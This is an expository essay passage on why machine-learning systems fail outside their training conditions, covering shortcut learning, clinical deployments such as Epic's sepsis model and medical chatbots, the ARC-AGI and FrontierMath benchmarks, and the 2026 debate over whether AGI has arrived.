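A clinic then uses the detector to screen the general public, of whom 2% are ill. Among 1,000 people, 20 have the disease and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

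*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

The detector still classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90% in both places. Its all-clears are more reliable than in the test, since only 2 of the 884 people it clears are ill, compared with 50 out of 500. But five out of six alarms that a nurse has to follow up are false. The specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.8% for 90% of the alarms to be right at this base rate and the same sensitivity.

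A clinic that knows its base rate can do this calculation before it buys the system, and can use the alarms to decide who gets a second, better test. The other changes are harder to handle. A model usually needs new examples when the kinds of input change or when the relation between inputs and answers changes, and people may keep reacting to a system for as long as it is in use.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment that shows why a change in the inputs can reduce performance so much. The researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes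 in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

A network could have classified the original pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answers on a random test set, so it can't show which one the network learned. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and pixel counting fails when their sizes are changed. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on a random test set but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

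Nothing in the training pictures favours the shape rule, though most people would say it is obviously the right one. But the network's design can favour it. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, so it could not have used the position rule.

Photographs offer similar shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass but then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Others relied so heavily on surface texture that they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Animals learn shortcuts too. Some laboratory rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although the researchers first thought the rats were using subtle differences in colour that their eyes should hardly have been able to see.

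Geirhos and colleagues argued that many shortcuts would remain even in data sets several orders of magnitude larger, because the associations behind them exist in the world. A million more photographs of cows will mostly show cows on grass. More data help if they include unusual combinations, such as cows on beaches, or if engineers separate the object from its surroundings.

### Why two models with the same score can behave differently

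Suppose a classifier scores each photograph as *a* × (cow shape) + *b* × (grass), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and answers "cow" if the score is above 0.5. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and the other pictures contain neither cows nor grass. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly, because cows get a score of 1 and everything else gets 0. A cow on a beach gets a score of *a*. A classifier with *a* = 0.9 recognises it and one with *a* = 0.2 doesn't, although their results would be identical on the training data and on a random test set.

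D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Which one it produces can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random seed used to set the starting weights. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained models that differed only in such details. They ran stress tests, which check how a model performs on particular groups of people, on data collected differently, or on inputs with a single feature altered. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models that scored the same on the usual test got different results on the stress tests.

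Underspecification is a different problem from misleading training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the marks in the training photographs may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs don't show. In that case, the classifier with the best test score has to use the ink, and if engineers train it twice, both copies will fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With an underspecified procedure, a classifier that uses the right features would do just as well on the test, but nothing in the procedure favors it, and two copies can fail in different ways.

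Retraining a model with the same code and data can therefore make it worse in use without changing its test score. But models that use the right features can score equally well, so engineers who add stress tests can often pick a more robust model without losing accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that a good fit to the data necessarily leads to poor performance outside the laboratory.

### Medical systems in the field

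Some of the best-documented cases come from hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

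A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.80 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai, but 0.72 on those from NIH. The one trained at NIH fell from 0.75 on NIH X-rays to 0.70 on Mount Sinai's. Neither did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from its own training site, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for a precise comparison.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network on both Mount Sinai and NIH images. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two systems but only 0.82 in Indiana, because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.86. Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both. Most of the jointly trained network's apparent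 improvement came from telling the hospitals apart, since it scored 0.81 among Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the network trained only there, and did no better than the local network at NIH.

To check this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the network did as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one site, the network's score on the original hospitals rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This shows how a hospital could buy a worse product because it had a better test score, although the network tested here was a research reproduction of the well-known CheXNet, not a deployed system.

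Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had different problems. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and results can take ten weeks. Google's network had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests and could in principle give a result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

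For safety, the system rejected photographs below a certain quality. Nurses often had to work in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays. A patient whose photograph was rejected still needed to see a specialist, even though the network hadn't made a wrong diagnosis. A test on good photographs could not have shown how often the system would reject them in practice.

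*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, reports a larger trial of Google's system in Thailand's national screening programme. The trial ran between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. The system's accuracy in identifying cases that threatened a patient's vision was 94.7%. Accuracy can be misleading when a condition is rare, as the base-rate example shows, and regional specialists checked every image. Still, the network's diagnoses remained accurate in ordinary clinics. The difficulties that Beede and colleagues described came mainly from lighting, equipment and the organisation of care.

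The most widely deployed of these systems did much worse. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model in 2018 that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays.

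Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model raised an alarm for 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of its alarms were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, so its alarms rarely gave doctors new information.

A change in patients explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the clinically useful one. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors do, which is another case of optimising a proxy. But performance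 also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 paper, reports that outside tests of this first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. The old model, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site.

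Conditions at each hospital still made a large difference. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or miss many cases. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were right. The model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University, yet only 20% of its alarms were right in Cleveland, compared with 26% in Oregon. This was because sepsis was rarer in Cleveland, where about 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had it, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

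Doctors' reactions also make such a model hard to evaluate. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to do both, the alarm helps create the label that makes it look correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites didn't change after the new model arrived, so this effect was probably small. The study didn't measure whether the model saves lives.

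By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version shows that these systems can work outside the conditions of their original training if someone measures their local performance and adjusts them, though an engineer at an organisation still using the first might reasonably have a low opinion of machine learning. The term "controlled conditions" overstates what these systems need, since nobody controls who arrives at an emergency department.

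### Does broader training data solve the problem?

Optimists have a serious reply to the claim about controlled conditions, which is that language models learn from a vast range of text, while the hospital models learned from one kind of record. A distribution shift does harm when it produces cases unlike any in the training data, and few cases will be like that if developers train on nearly everything people write. A classifier trained only on photographs of cows in pastures will fail to recognize a cow on a beach, but a training set that covered the whole internet would probably include cows on beaches. On this argument, developers don't have to build a model that can handle unfamiliar cases, because they can make such cases rare.

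Another advantage of language models is that users can tell them what has changed. A doctor can tell a chatbot that only 2% of the patients at a clinic have a disease, or that the hospital has a new scanner, and a good model can take this into account. A spam filter can't use such information until someone retrains it. In 2026, agents from more than one laboratory also acted on real outside systems during tests, which is evidence against the idea that AI works only in closed settings.

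The argument has limits, though. Geirhos and colleagues' warning about scale also applies to text, since a larger collection repeats common associations more often. But they wrote in 2020 and drew mostly on image classifiers, so their evidence doesn't settle how far today's language models rely on shortcuts. Broad training data also can't cover changes after training ends or supply facts missing from the input, such as a symptom a patient forgets to mention.

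### Language models and the public

A large randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, shows how much missing information can matter. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department. Some used a language model, while a control group used other sources, such as online searches.

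AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) describes a study that used ten health scenarios to test three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The models usually named the right condition when the researchers gave them a scenario directly. People who used the models identified it only about a third of the time and chose the right course of action in about 45% of cases, no better than the control group.

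Bean and colleagues found three causes. Users often didn't know which details the model needed. The models could give very different answers to slightly different versions of a question. They also mixed good and bad advice, which users had trouble telling apart. AFP adds that some people misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

Only some of this is a distribution shift in the strict sense. An exam question is a complete description written by an expert, whereas a worried person might type one sentence and leave out the decisive symptom. That is a change in the inputs, and critics of machine learning would recognise the models' sensitivity to wording as a weakness of older systems too. But even a perfect doctor would make mistakes if given the same sentence and unable to ask questions. A user ignoring good advice isn't evidence of a narrow model, although it does affect whether the product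 helps.

The study has two important limitations as evidence about AI in 2026. All three models date from 2024, so they were old by the time the results appeared. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone really in pain may describe it differently or keep asking until the answer makes sense. Neither limitation justifies judging a medical chatbot by its exam results, the practice the researchers mainly objected to.

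Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a study at Dartmouth in which newer models had some of the same problems. The researchers trained six language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025), on more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and clinicians, then had them draft replies to real patients' messages. The models tended to diagnose and suggest treatment without first asking, as a clinician would, when the pain started or how bad it was. They did well at expressing empathy and at routine matters such as repeat prescriptions. The training conversations were of the same kind as the test messages, so unfamiliar data can hardly explain the failure to ask questions.

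### Systems that ask questions, and trained users

*A prospective clinical feasibility study* tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot for interviewing patients, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 98 people who had booked an urgent appointment had a text conversation with AMIE and then saw a doctor. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Clinicians watched every conversation and could intervene. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, they never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they found one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases.

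*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) concludes that AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', although AMIE had no access to medical records. This result is much better than those with GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and it came from patients with real complaints. But in 44 cases the doctors could read the conversation before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't always independent of AMIE's. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and received its funding from Google's parent company. The sample is also small. Even if one conversation in 33 were dangerous enough to require a stop, a sample of 98 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

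*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a much larger trial at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's routine care, to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and had experts judge whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish any benefit.

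The trial's reviewers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone, which matters for the claim about controlled conditions because busy clinics in a poorer country are a demanding place to use a model. But treatment failed for only one patient in 50, which left little room for improvement, and other measures, such as the quality of diagnoses, might show an effect that the failure rate doesn't.

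Medical training seems to help people get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from 2026 with 68 students, those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. The result with the public was nearly the opposite. The students presumably knew which findings to mention and could recognise a plausible answer, but they were also solving prepared cases, which tend to contain the necessary facts.

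Even doctors don't always notice when a model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with the help of a model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers or citations were incorrect. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they accepted some of its mistakes. In a clinic, such errors would enter the medical record under the doctor's name, and an engineer who later used the record to check the model would count them as correct.

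## Narrow and general: how breadth is tested

People call a machine learning system narrow for at least four reasons:

- It does only one task, such as labelling photographs.
- It does many tasks, but only tasks close to its training data.
- Its ability is uneven, so that it does some very hard tasks well and fails at others that most people find easy.
- It stops learning when training ends, and can't pick up a lasting skill from its work as an employee does.

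An image classifier from 2015 was narrow in nearly all these ways. It chose from a fixed list of labels, did badly on photographs unlike those it was trained on, and kept the same weights until an engineer retrained it. The exception was uneven ability, which hardly applied to a system that did only one task.

The most capable language models of 2026 write programs, translate, prove theorems and operate computers, so they are not narrow in the sense of doing only one task. Their ability is uneven, as their makers admit. Their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use, although the models can learn a good deal within one conversation. People disagree most about whether the models can do tasks unlike anything in their training. This is hard to test because the training data cover much of what people have written, and developers rarely publish the data.

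### Chollet's definition and the first ARC tests

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill doesn't show general ability, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair measurement has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they couldn't anticipate, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may therefore beat a person who has played a few thousand, even if the program isn't more intelligent.

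*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. This objection matters little for the narrow-tool view, which holds that current systems lack the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests, and its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes all three versions. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised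 answers don't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

In 2020 a competition drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores then stayed below 20% until 2024, while language models grew much larger. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, brought another large advance. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

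ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, in which several rules may act together. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, while the best commercial model that December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to a copy of ARC Prize's post on Longterm Wiki. Seven months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

ARC Prize thinks that training on similar puzzles explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. But ARC Prize also says that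 reasoning models have a real but limited ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that earlier language models lacked it.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player is given no instructions and has to find out what each key does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Later levels combine the ideas of earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

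The score depends on efficiency. If *h* is the number of actions that the median successful person needed for a level, and *a* the number that the model needed, the model's score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the person on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model won 60% of the games.

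At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%, but these numbers measure different things. The human figure means that people could solve every game, not that ordinary people score nearly 100%, as is commonly believed. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of about ten testers completed it. The table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, solved the whole game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% by the rule used for models. Testers had at most 30 minutes per game, so some might have done better with more time.

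When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* compares those two scores with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

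### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize ran the same model on the same private games with different harnesses. Its Standard harness, which it uses for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. OpenAI had complained about this arrangement in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

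OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that its products use. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, gives a model this kind of memory. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

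The 62.7% measures how well Astra copes when it has to decide for itself what to record, and it is the right number to compare with other companies' models. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory its maker designed for it, and it is a better number to compare with people, who also remembered what they had been thinking. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even Astra's 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although Astra played private games that are harder than the public ones used for that estimate.

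Some of the problem-solving can also come from the harness. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that settings any customer can use are fair, but software made for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, isn't. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness. That result would need confirmation on private games, because a program that only replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public ones.

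### How far the result shows general learning

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient even after models could solve the games. Astra explored a game, wrote its rules in a compact notation of its own and then planned with them, which a system that could only reproduce familiar answers could not have done.

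But the test counts only the actions in the game, while Chollet's definition also takes earlier practice into account. Developers knew the format from a preview in July 2025 and could have trained their models on thousands of invented games. A model with that much practice might learn another game of the same kind in few moves, and no human tester had comparable preparation. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games different from the public ones, and it regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

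An independent test of Opus 5 gives some reason for caution. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4. That was about the same as two other models it had clearly beaten or was expected to beat on ARC-AGI-3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC's games. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. This is one person's benchmark and concerns a different model from Astra, but more tests of this kind would help a lot in determining how far the skill transfers.

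### FrontierMath and uneven ability

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, whose answers a program can check. It had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, because a model that could solve the problems without errors in 2025 would have scored far above 5%.

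A FrontierMath problem may require years of specialist study, whereas the ARC games require almost no knowledge. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, yet the same model scored 7.8% on the ARC games, which ordinary people can play. Many writers call such a profile "jagged". But the two settings showed that the harness caused a good part of this contrast, so a weakness that looks fundamental may come from how the testers connected the model to the task. Two months later, Astra did well on both FrontierMath and ARC.

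The *ARC-AGI-3* paper offers a general explanation for this unevenness. It says developers can automate a field if the model already knows enough about it and a program can check its answers, which reinforcement learning requires. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The paper says human reasoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. That claim is too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about medicine, but people can usually get started in a new field with much less material than a model needs.

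Newer models are still uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a broad index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 in programming and three other models in office work. On a test of factual recall and invented answers, scored from −100 to +100, it got only 54, which was still the best result of any model. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in an interview that R&D World quotes that models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. He expected AGI within a couple of years "in a way that is still going to be jagged".

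### What is still missing

Critics most often say that models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills and facts from experience after deployment. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy listed it among the main gaps because a user can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. Two weeks after Astra's release, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* still listed an inability to learn among the models' shortcomings. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn quickly during a game, but the software stores what the model learns as text, and the weights stay the same. The test doesn't measure whether playing nine games makes a player better at the tenth.

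Saved notes can make up for some of this. An agent that finds out how a company files its invoices can write down the procedure, and the harness can supply the note the next day. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which customer complaints will turn into lawsuits. Notes also take up space in the context window that the model needs for its current work.

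Long-term memory is a closely related gap. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra's two results show that memory still matters a lot, since the model scored 37 percentage points lower when it had to rely on its own notes, but also that ordinary software can supply the memory for a game. Neither result shows whether a model could keep track of a project over several months.

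None of these tests measures physical skill, because the ARC games wait for the player and FrontierMath needs only text. Self-driving cars are the most successful example of machine learning in the physical world, though Waymo's cars still needed the human help that Brooks described in July 2026. Brockman limited his forecast to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Many definitions of AGI also leave out physical skill, so its absence counts against only some claims that AGI has arrived.

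The gap most relevant to the narrow-tool view is the lack of dependable transfer. ARC-AGI-3 shows that transfer can happen, and Ning's puzzles suggest that it can fail when a task combines familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. A buyer can't yet infer from a model's success on one set of new tasks that it will succeed on another.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. The four researchers, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, took humans as the standard and argued that a fair test shouldn't hold machines to a higher one. An individual human counts as generally intelligent without being the best at anything.

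Chen and colleagues looked for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, who summarised the essay for the University of California, describes three levels, in ascending order: adequate conversation, expert performance such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is beyond almost any person. Their evidence, extracted in part on the website Briefly, includes a Turing test in March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

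Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They wrote that the term had originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and cited the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Good scores on well-known tests are weak evidence of general intelligence, because companies can train for benchmarks and simple chatbots have fooled judges in Turing tests with conversational tricks.

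They also argued that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their judgments often agreed, but when there was little evidence, the models gave confident answers while the people withheld judgment.

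The critics are right about the Turing test, which measures how well a system imitates a person in conversation. Their argument is weaker against Chen and colleagues' other examples. A model can't pass a mathematics olympiad by fooling the judges, and the problems are new each year. But the problems are similar in kind to earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how the same model would do in a field where developers had trained it less heavily.

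*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. In ordinary use, the second term implies much more, including the ability to take over most human work. A reader could agree that today's models have a general kind of intelligence and still deny that the technology investors are waiting for has arrived.

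Astra's release in September renewed the dispute. According to Musser, OpenAI says that AGI may have arrived with Astra or be imminent. On its launch page, the company emphasises scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the model a step change, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the real world lacks the fixed rules and clear goals of its games.

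Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared months before Astra that AGI had been achieved. His working definition was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. His claim about AGI is much weaker than it sounds, and Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI.

Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who helped establish the field of AGI, were unconvinced in September. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagrees. He says AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could already attempt almost any task put to them in words.

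### Whether each side moves the standard

Chen and colleagues complain that after every success, sceptics find something else that machines can't do. ARC Prize is an obvious candidate for this criticism, since it has replaced its test twice after models improved. During the preview of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that as long as a wide gap between human and artificial intelligence remained, "we do not have AGI". It later called its human test data the "receipt" for the claim that AGI didn't exist. When Astra then closed the gap on that test, ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI.

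This is consistent, because a large gap can show that AGI is absent even if closing the gap wouldn't show that AGI is present, just as failing an eye test rules someone out as a pilot but passing it doesn't qualify them. In March 2026, when every model still scored below 1%, the foundation had also announced work on a fourth version and plans for a fifth (TBPN Digest, 2026). It made the test slightly easier by replacing the second-best human player with the median one as the scoring baseline. But its slogans encouraged people to treat the gap as a measure of the distance to AGI, and it can no longer use this test as evidence of that distance.

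Marcus has been consistent on the main point: by his own account, he has written since 1998 that such systems have trouble outside their training. The reply in *Nature* is less consistent. It cites Legg and Hutter's definition, which concerns what an agent achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a small version of the test that definition suggests, with dozens of unfamiliar environments and a goal to discover in each. Critics who accept the definition should therefore count Astra's result as evidence of generality, even if they find it insufficient. They can't reject it merely because behaviour doesn't reveal the process behind it, since the definition is also about behaviour.

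On the other side, Chen and colleagues use tests that existed long before language models, rather than easier ones invented after the fact. Turing proposed his in 1950, and olympiads are also decades old. Agüera y Arcas has held the same position since 2023. Huang's definition, however, is far easier to meet than most, and few people would have accepted it ten years ago.

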